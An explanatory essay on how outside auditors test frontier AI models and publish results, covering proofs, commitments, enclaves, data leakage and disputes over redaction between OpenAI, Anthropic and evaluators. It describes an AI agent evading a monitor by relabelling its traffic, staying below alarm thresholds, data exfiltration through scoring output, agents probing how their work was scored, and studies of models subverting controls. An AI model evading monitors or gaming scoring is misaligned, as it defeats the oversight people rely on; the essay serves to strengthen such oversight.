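Many proof systems turn the equations into polynomials, because two different polynomials agree at very few points. For example, *x*² and 3*x* − 2 are equal only when *x* is 1 or 2. In general, two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If an honest calculation and a false one give different polynomials of degree one million, and the checker compares them at one point picked at random from 2⁶¹, the chance of missing the lie is at most

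10⁶/2⁶¹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹³,

or less than one in a trillion. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the values at the chosen point reveal nothing about the weights.

The proof protects the model but not the test, because the developer needs the questions to produce it. The auditor can at least wait until the developer has published the hash of its weights before handing over the questions. The developer then can't train that model on them, but it can train its next model on them, so the auditor can use each question for only one model.

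The other problem is that these proofs are slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues judged in 2025 that a proof system by South and colleagues was orders of magnitude slower than their own method, which uses an enclave. The enclave would need about 15 hours and $5.80 to produce 500 answers of 200 tokens each. A system 100 times slower would need about 63 days and $580. These figures are for a compressed model far smaller than the leading ones. Proofs about training are slow for the same reason.

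An auditor could save time with a spot check. The developer would run all 500 questions normally and publish a hash that commits it to every answer. The auditor would then pick 50 answers at random, and the developer would have to prove only those, which would take a tenth of the computing time. If the developer had faked 25 of the 500 answers, the auditor would have a 93% chance of catching at least one. A developer that faked only one answer would go undetected 90% of the time, but one answer in 500 rarely changes a score much.

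### Publishing a hash now and the document later

The hash that fixes the answers in a spot check is a commitment. Commitments need no special hardware and take a fraction of a second to make:

1. The author adds a long random number to a document and hashes the two together.
2. The author publishes the hash somewhere that records the date.
3. Later, the author publishes the document and the random number. Anyone can hash them again and check that the result is the same.

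Without the random number, readers could guess a short document. If an auditor commits to the sentence "The model failed *n* of 40 chemistry prompts", there are only 41 possible versions, and anyone could hash them all to find the match. A random number of 128 binary digits multiplies the possibilities by about 3 × 10³⁸.

An auditor who finds a jailbreak may write a report that would be dangerous to publish before the developer has fixed the problem. If the auditor publishes the report's hash immediately, readers can later check that nobody toned the report down during the delay. Committing to the questions and pass mark in the same way before seeing the model can also protect the developer, because the auditor can't then make the test harder to get a more dramatic result.

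A commitment proves only that a document existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. The document may still be wrong. The author can also refuse to publish it, or commit to several versions and publish the most convenient one. Someone who wants to look like a good forecaster could write all 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the correct set.

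To prevent this, a public log could number each author's commitments and set a deadline for the author to reveal every document. A regulator could hold sealed copies in case the author refuses. Auditors should also be careful about what they write next to the hash, because attackers who read that a sealed report concerns the weapons filter of a named model will know where to look, even though they can learn nothing from the hash itself.

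### What the results give away

All these methods protect what goes into a test, but somebody still has to receive the result. The tracker attack works on exact counts from any interface, including an enclave, and even a perfect proof doesn't make a dangerous score safe to publish.

The size of the result limits how much it can reveal about the weights. If the enclave releases only the number of failures in 500 prompts, there are 501 possible results, which carry at most

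log₂ 501 ≈ 9 bits.

If a test releases 500 answers of 1,000 characters each, at 8 bits per character, they could carry up to 4 million bits. A dishonest auditor could write scoring code that hides pieces of the model's weights in those answers. A list of approved operations wouldn't necessarily stop this, because the data would leave in the permitted output. Four million bits is a small part of a model with billions of weights, but the auditor might run the test many times.

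The auditor often needs the longer output. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff received the model's answers and graded them, so any unsafe answer about weapons would have left the enclave and reached AVERI as readable text. An automatic judge inside the enclave would have kept such text there, but AVERI would then have had to trust that the judge's errors were small. Apollo Research wants to study models at several points during training, which requires large amounts of the models' written reasoning. Competitors could learn from that material. MINT Research reports that Apollo suggests working on machines the developer controls and limiting how fast data can leave them.

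*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar control for auditors who want to see a model's activations. Auditors would work through a standard interface that returns measurements instead of raw weights, and a separate stage would check and limit all output. The enclave could apply ordinary disclosure control at that stage, with rules both sides approve in advance: a minimum group size, a check against earlier results, added noise, and a cap on the number of runs.

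According to the proposal, the enclaves are ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that developers and auditors use.

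## Redaction and the right to publish

In an embedded assessment, outside auditors work in the developer's offices, use some of the same systems and documents as its staff, and talk to its engineers. A program that limits what leaves a secure enclave can't limit what auditors learn from these conversations. Before the auditors publish their report, the developer usually reads it and asks them to redact certain passages. How much the public learns depends largely on whether the developer can insist on these redactions.

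### Four levels of disclosure

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, the system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and let it avoid monitoring entirely.

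METR later described this flaw in a public report on four developers, all of which had agreed that it didn't need their approval to publish. It could have disclosed much less. The table applies the paper's four levels of disclosure to the flaw:

| Level | What the public reads | What readers gain | What an attacker gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Statement that a review took place | METR reviewed Anthropic's monitoring in March | They can ask about the results | Almost nothing |
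| Summary report | Some agents could avoid the monitoring, and Anthropic should close the gap | They can judge how serious the problem is | The knowledge that a gap exists |
| Detailed report | The monitoring relied on a label that one setting could change | They can check the reasoning and look for the same flaw elsewhere | A working method, until Anthropic fixes the flaw |

The attacker here could be an intruder in Anthropic's network or a misbehaving AI agent. Once the developer has closed the gap, the detailed version is much less dangerous, and other developers can still learn from it.

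A summary report can include a rating on a standard scale, so that readers can compare developers or follow one over time. This works only if the assessments have similar scope and use similar methods. As with MLCommons grades, attackers can also use the ratings to identify the weakest developer, though not to learn how to exploit the weakness.

A bare statement that a review took place may mislead people who take it as a sign of approval. It is still useful if the contract has an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings but not the purpose and dates of the assessment. Suppose auditors carry out ten assessments, four of them have unfavourable results, and the developer blocks three of those four. The public sees seven reports, and only one of them (14%) is unfavourable. Readers who know about the three blocked assessments can work out that the true share is somewhere between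 10% and 40%. (The numbers are invented.)

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have a short time to point out errors and ask for narrowly defined redactions. The auditor would control the text and tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then say publicly which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out.

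### What the contracts allow

Until recently, OpenAI could block outside assessors from publishing their reports. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which required assessors to submit any publication for written approval. The contracts defined confidential information to include the output of unreleased models, anything the assessor discovered by using them, and the terms of the contract, so an assessor could have needed permission even to tell readers about these restrictions. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several critical evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, published reports after such a review.

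An assessor can make this kind of control more visible by disclosing edits to the text, so that readers can at least ask what was removed. METR disclosed an edit in its 2025 review of OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. OpenAI recorded which of the outside reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

The terms of OpenAI's later embedded assessments vary:

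| Assessor | Time at OpenAI | What OpenAI can keep out of the report | What the assessor can tell readers anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood Research, July and August 2026 | Six days | Any non-public information | The agreed description of the scope and terms |
| Apollo Research, from November 2026 | Four months | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | The conditions of the work, and how redactions affect the conclusions |
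| Transluce, from December 2026 | Six weeks | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with three researchers and seven agreed questions. OpenAI had planned for only two days, but agreed to two more visits after the researchers pointed out limitations in early versions of their report. The researchers couldn't get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

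OpenAI's right to redact was very broad, but the published report was still informative. It explained the methods, the limits on access and the significance of the redactions. It also found that one of the agents' main motives was to learn how their work was scored. On a plain reading of the terms, OpenAI could have removed that finding, so the public learned of it because OpenAI chose not to object. Another developer might object to publishing a similar finding.

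### Findings without evidence

Apollo's agreement gives it firmer rights. Six of its staff will examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them, and Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, "including evidence behind our conclusions", but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

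Suppose Apollo finds that training rewarded a model for getting round restrictions, and bases this on 12 training tasks. OpenAI couldn't remove the conclusion just because it is embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to remove the 12 tasks, since competitors would like to see them. If OpenAI then disputed the conclusion in public, readers would have no way to tell who was right. Apollo could say that the evidence was missing but not what it showed. (The case is invented.)

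The agreement is stricter about conversations with staff. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from a log. Such a rule makes sense because an employee may be mistaken or may reveal something unrelated to the assessment, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true statement for which there is no other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

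The non-profit research lab Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests of its models for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about such models. Inside access matters most for these models, because developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, but the public will learn the least about them.

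The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

The interpretability company Goodfire is also part of the programme. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which may make OpenAI's models safer without outsiders learning much about them.

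### The companies' reasons

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings without the company editing them, apart from limited redactions. OpenAI promised editorial independence a few days later.

In private, both companies were asking for more control than that. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Both measures address leaks to competitors without limiting what evaluators can write, whereas control over publication can also block unwelcome findings.

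The companies' worry has some basis. Another person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company regards as crucial intellectual property. For example, a new training method may make a model both better than its rivals and harder to monitor. An evaluator would then have to describe the method to explain the risk properly.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that until at least 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it has already worked with choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that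 it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes only secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

Under Anthropic's distinction, the company has the most control over the firms with the least experience dealing with it. These firms may make more mistakes, but they are also the least able to tell whether a requested change corrects an error or softens a criticism.

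Developers have a better argument for delaying publication than for permanently controlling it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. If METR had published the monitoring flaw on the day it found it, any agent or intruder inside Anthropic's network that learned of the flaw could have exploited it.

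### The critics and the dispute over scope

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but many safety researchers think the company's new safety programme falls far short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal messages.

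Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. This could discourage employees who have something awkward to report. Von Arx also values interviews because employees can tell an assessor what it has overlooked. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

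Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the partners are credible, but he doesn't think it fulfils Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own access, saying it is not comparable to an employee's.

In early December the argument moved from what Apollo could publish to what it could see. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

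Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the contract, but Apollo's November announcement listed four areas: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence from one part of one model's training could at most answer the first question for that model.

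A strong right to publish is of little use if the developer can narrow the audit's scope, because the developer doesn't need to redact what the auditor never sees. Apollo Research had some protection because it could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the arrangement. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, a complaint like Meinke's might have needed OpenAI's approval.

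### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has explicit rules on redaction. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and to report on catastrophic risks and on the role of outside evaluators when they release a new model. They may remove what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They then have two duties:

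- **Explain the redaction.** The published version must describe the kind of material that the developer removed and its reason for doing so, as far as the reason itself allows.
- **Keep the original.** The developer must retain the unredacted information for five years.

A developer that redacts the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm, for example, could write "alarm threshold removed to protect cybersecurity" in its place. Readers learn that the threshold exists and what kind of harm the developer fears. If the state later suspects that the reason was false, there should still be an unredacted original to compare with the published text.

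Nobody has to approve the redaction beforehand, however, and the rules treat trade secrets and public safety as equally valid reasons for it. The rules also apply only to documents that the developer itself must publish, so they don't give outside auditors a right to publish their own reports. Apollo and Transluce depend on their contracts for that right.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The European Commission's AI Office gets the fuller documents, which makes this a legal form of tiered access. But the Code doesn't require developers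 to mark each omission and explain it to the public, as California does, so a reader of a short summary may not know whether the developer had little to report or left a lot out.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. If such audits become routine, the terms on which auditors can publish will affect far more people.

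### How redaction fails

A developer that decides what to keep secret in a report about itself has a conflict of interest. It can abuse this power without lying, because the same fact can be both dangerous and embarrassing. Suppose an auditor finds that a monitor misses 30% of an agent's sabotage attempts. The developer can honestly argue that publishing the figure would encourage attackers. Publishing it would also alarm customers and investors, while Anthropic and OpenAI are both seeking very high valuations. If the developer withholds the figure, nobody outside the company can tell which concern was decisive, and the company's own staff may not know either.

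Readers may respond by assuming the worst. Suppose half of an auditor's results are unfavourable, and the developer redacts nine out of ten of those but only one out of ten of the favourable ones. A reader who comes across a redacted result can then calculate the chance that it is unfavourable:

(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If developers redact only unfavourable results, a redaction nearly gives the result away. It also harms honest developers, because readers who expect this behaviour will distrust a redaction made for a good reason. The developer and the assessor can avoid this by agreeing before the assessment which types of information will stay secret, whatever the results. If the report never includes alarm thresholds, for example, readers cannot infer from a missing threshold whether it was a good one. The same principle applies to an interface that decides whether to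 refuse a question without looking at the true answer.

Redactions can also fail when different audiences get different versions. In this example, an auditor has tested a monitor with 200 simulated attacks, 40 in each of five categories:

| | Public version | Customers' version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks missed in total | 31 of 200 | Removed |
| Missed in the four better categories | Removed | 3, 2, 4 and 1 |
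| Missed in the weakest category | Removed | Removed |

Neither version gives the figure for the weakest category. A customer who also reads the public version can work it out:

31 − (3 + 2 + 4 + 1) = 21.

The monitor misses 21 of 40 attacks in that category, more than half. If the customers' version names the other four categories and the full list of five is public, the customer also knows which category it is. (The numbers are invented.)

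The auditor can prevent this by nesting the versions, so that the customers' version includes everything in the public one and the regulator's includes everything in the customers'. Someone who has two versions then learns no more than someone who has only the fuller one. In the example, the customers' version would have to include the total, so the auditor could see from that document alone that readers can calculate the missing figure from the others.

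Nesting doesn't work if two audiences need different information. A regulator can safely see a trade secret that a rival developer can't, while the rival may need details of an attack that works on its own model too. The auditor then has to check the two versions against each other, along with everything already published.

### Deciding what to withhold

Auditors also need a rule for what they themselves should hold back, even if the developer asks for nothing. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A weakness counts as a security vulnerability if it meets these conditions:

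- Others can reproduce it, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would help them meaningfully.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce tells the developer about security vulnerabilities before it publishes them. A small minority of problems with safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, fall into this category, and the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring probably would too. Most problems with a model's behaviour, such as a tendency to flatter users, count as behavioural flaws instead.

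The third condition explains why a delay helps, because it gives the developer time to apply the fix. But developers can't repair downloaded copies of open-weight models, so a jailbreak in such a model may not be a security vulnerability if the definition is read literally. Publishing that jailbreak could still do more lasting harm than publishing one that the developer can fix.

For disputed redactions, one remedy proposed in 2026 combines four measures. It could work like this:

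1. **A signed threat model.** A named person at the developer states in writing who could misuse the passage, how they would do it, and what they would gain beyond what is already public.
2. **An independent committee.** People with no stake in the result read the passage and the statement, then decide.
3. **A public log.** It lists every redaction with its date and reason, but not its content.
4. **A review date.** On that date the committee decides again whether the passage needs to stay secret.

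Suppose a developer wants to redact two facts about a monitor: the threshold at which it raises an alarm, and its 30% miss rate. The threat model for the threshold is easy to write. An agent or intruder could use the number to try to stay just below the threshold, and couldn't easily learn it elsewhere. Few readers need the number, so the committee would probably allow the redaction and review it once the developer has changed the monitor.

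The argument that publishing the miss rate would help attackers is weaker, because the figure doesn't show which attempts succeed. Customers and regulators need the figure to judge whether they can rely on the monitor. The committee might give the developer 60 days to improve the monitor and then require publication. It would have to weigh the decision more carefully if the miss rate were 95%, since an attacker could then expect almost any attempt to work.

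Writing down the reason for a redaction helps separate safety concerns from commercial ones. A developer that fears competitors should have no objection to showing the passage to a regulator bound by confidentiality, and one that says the passage is dangerous should be able to name the danger. Constantin reports that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its assumptions and limits stated. A developer could meet the same standard when it claims that a passage is unsafe to publish.

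Someone with enough imagination can write a threat model for almost any fact, and signing it doesn't make the threat more likely. A signature mainly helps later, by letting others check whether the signer keeps predicting dangers that never appear. Even then, the signer's record is hard to judge, because keeping the passage secret may have prevented the danger.

The committee is the hardest part to set up. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will see Transluce's full report, which is better than having only the company's managers see it, but the committee belongs to the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests that the evaluator send a largely unredacted report to a government body if the developer and its board fail to act on serious problems. A government is more independent of the developer but may have its own reasons for secrecy.

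Reviewing every redaction would also take time. If three committee members each spend two hours on each of a report's 50 redactions, the work takes 300 hours. They could instead check ten at random, which would take 60 hours. This would probably expose a developer that often redacted without good reason, but would usually miss a single improper redaction, so the auditor should be able to send any redaction straight to the committee.

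A public log of redactions can itself reveal too much. From the entry "bypass of the biological weapons filter, removed on 3 March", attackers would learn that the auditor had beaten that safeguard. The log could instead list quarterly totals for broader categories, such as "four safeguard weaknesses, 11 trade secrets". Readers could still see whether a developer that talks mostly about safety makes most of its redactions for commercial reasons.

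The review date matters most if the redacted passage becomes public on that date unless the committee renews the redaction. If the passage stays secret until somebody asks for it, the date may pass unnoticed. A fixed date suits an alarm threshold or a flaw that the developer can repair, but not a method for making a weapon, which will be just as dangerous in five years. The date also has to fall before the developer can destroy the original. Under SB 53 a developer could do that after five years, so a committee that met in the sixth year might have nothing left to review.

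None of these measures would have resolved Apollo's complaint, because a log of redactions doesn't include documents that the auditor never received. Transluce's plan to publish its requests for access and OpenAI's answers comes closer to resolving it. If the log also listed those requests, a developer would have to give a reason for withholding material from the auditor as well as from the public.
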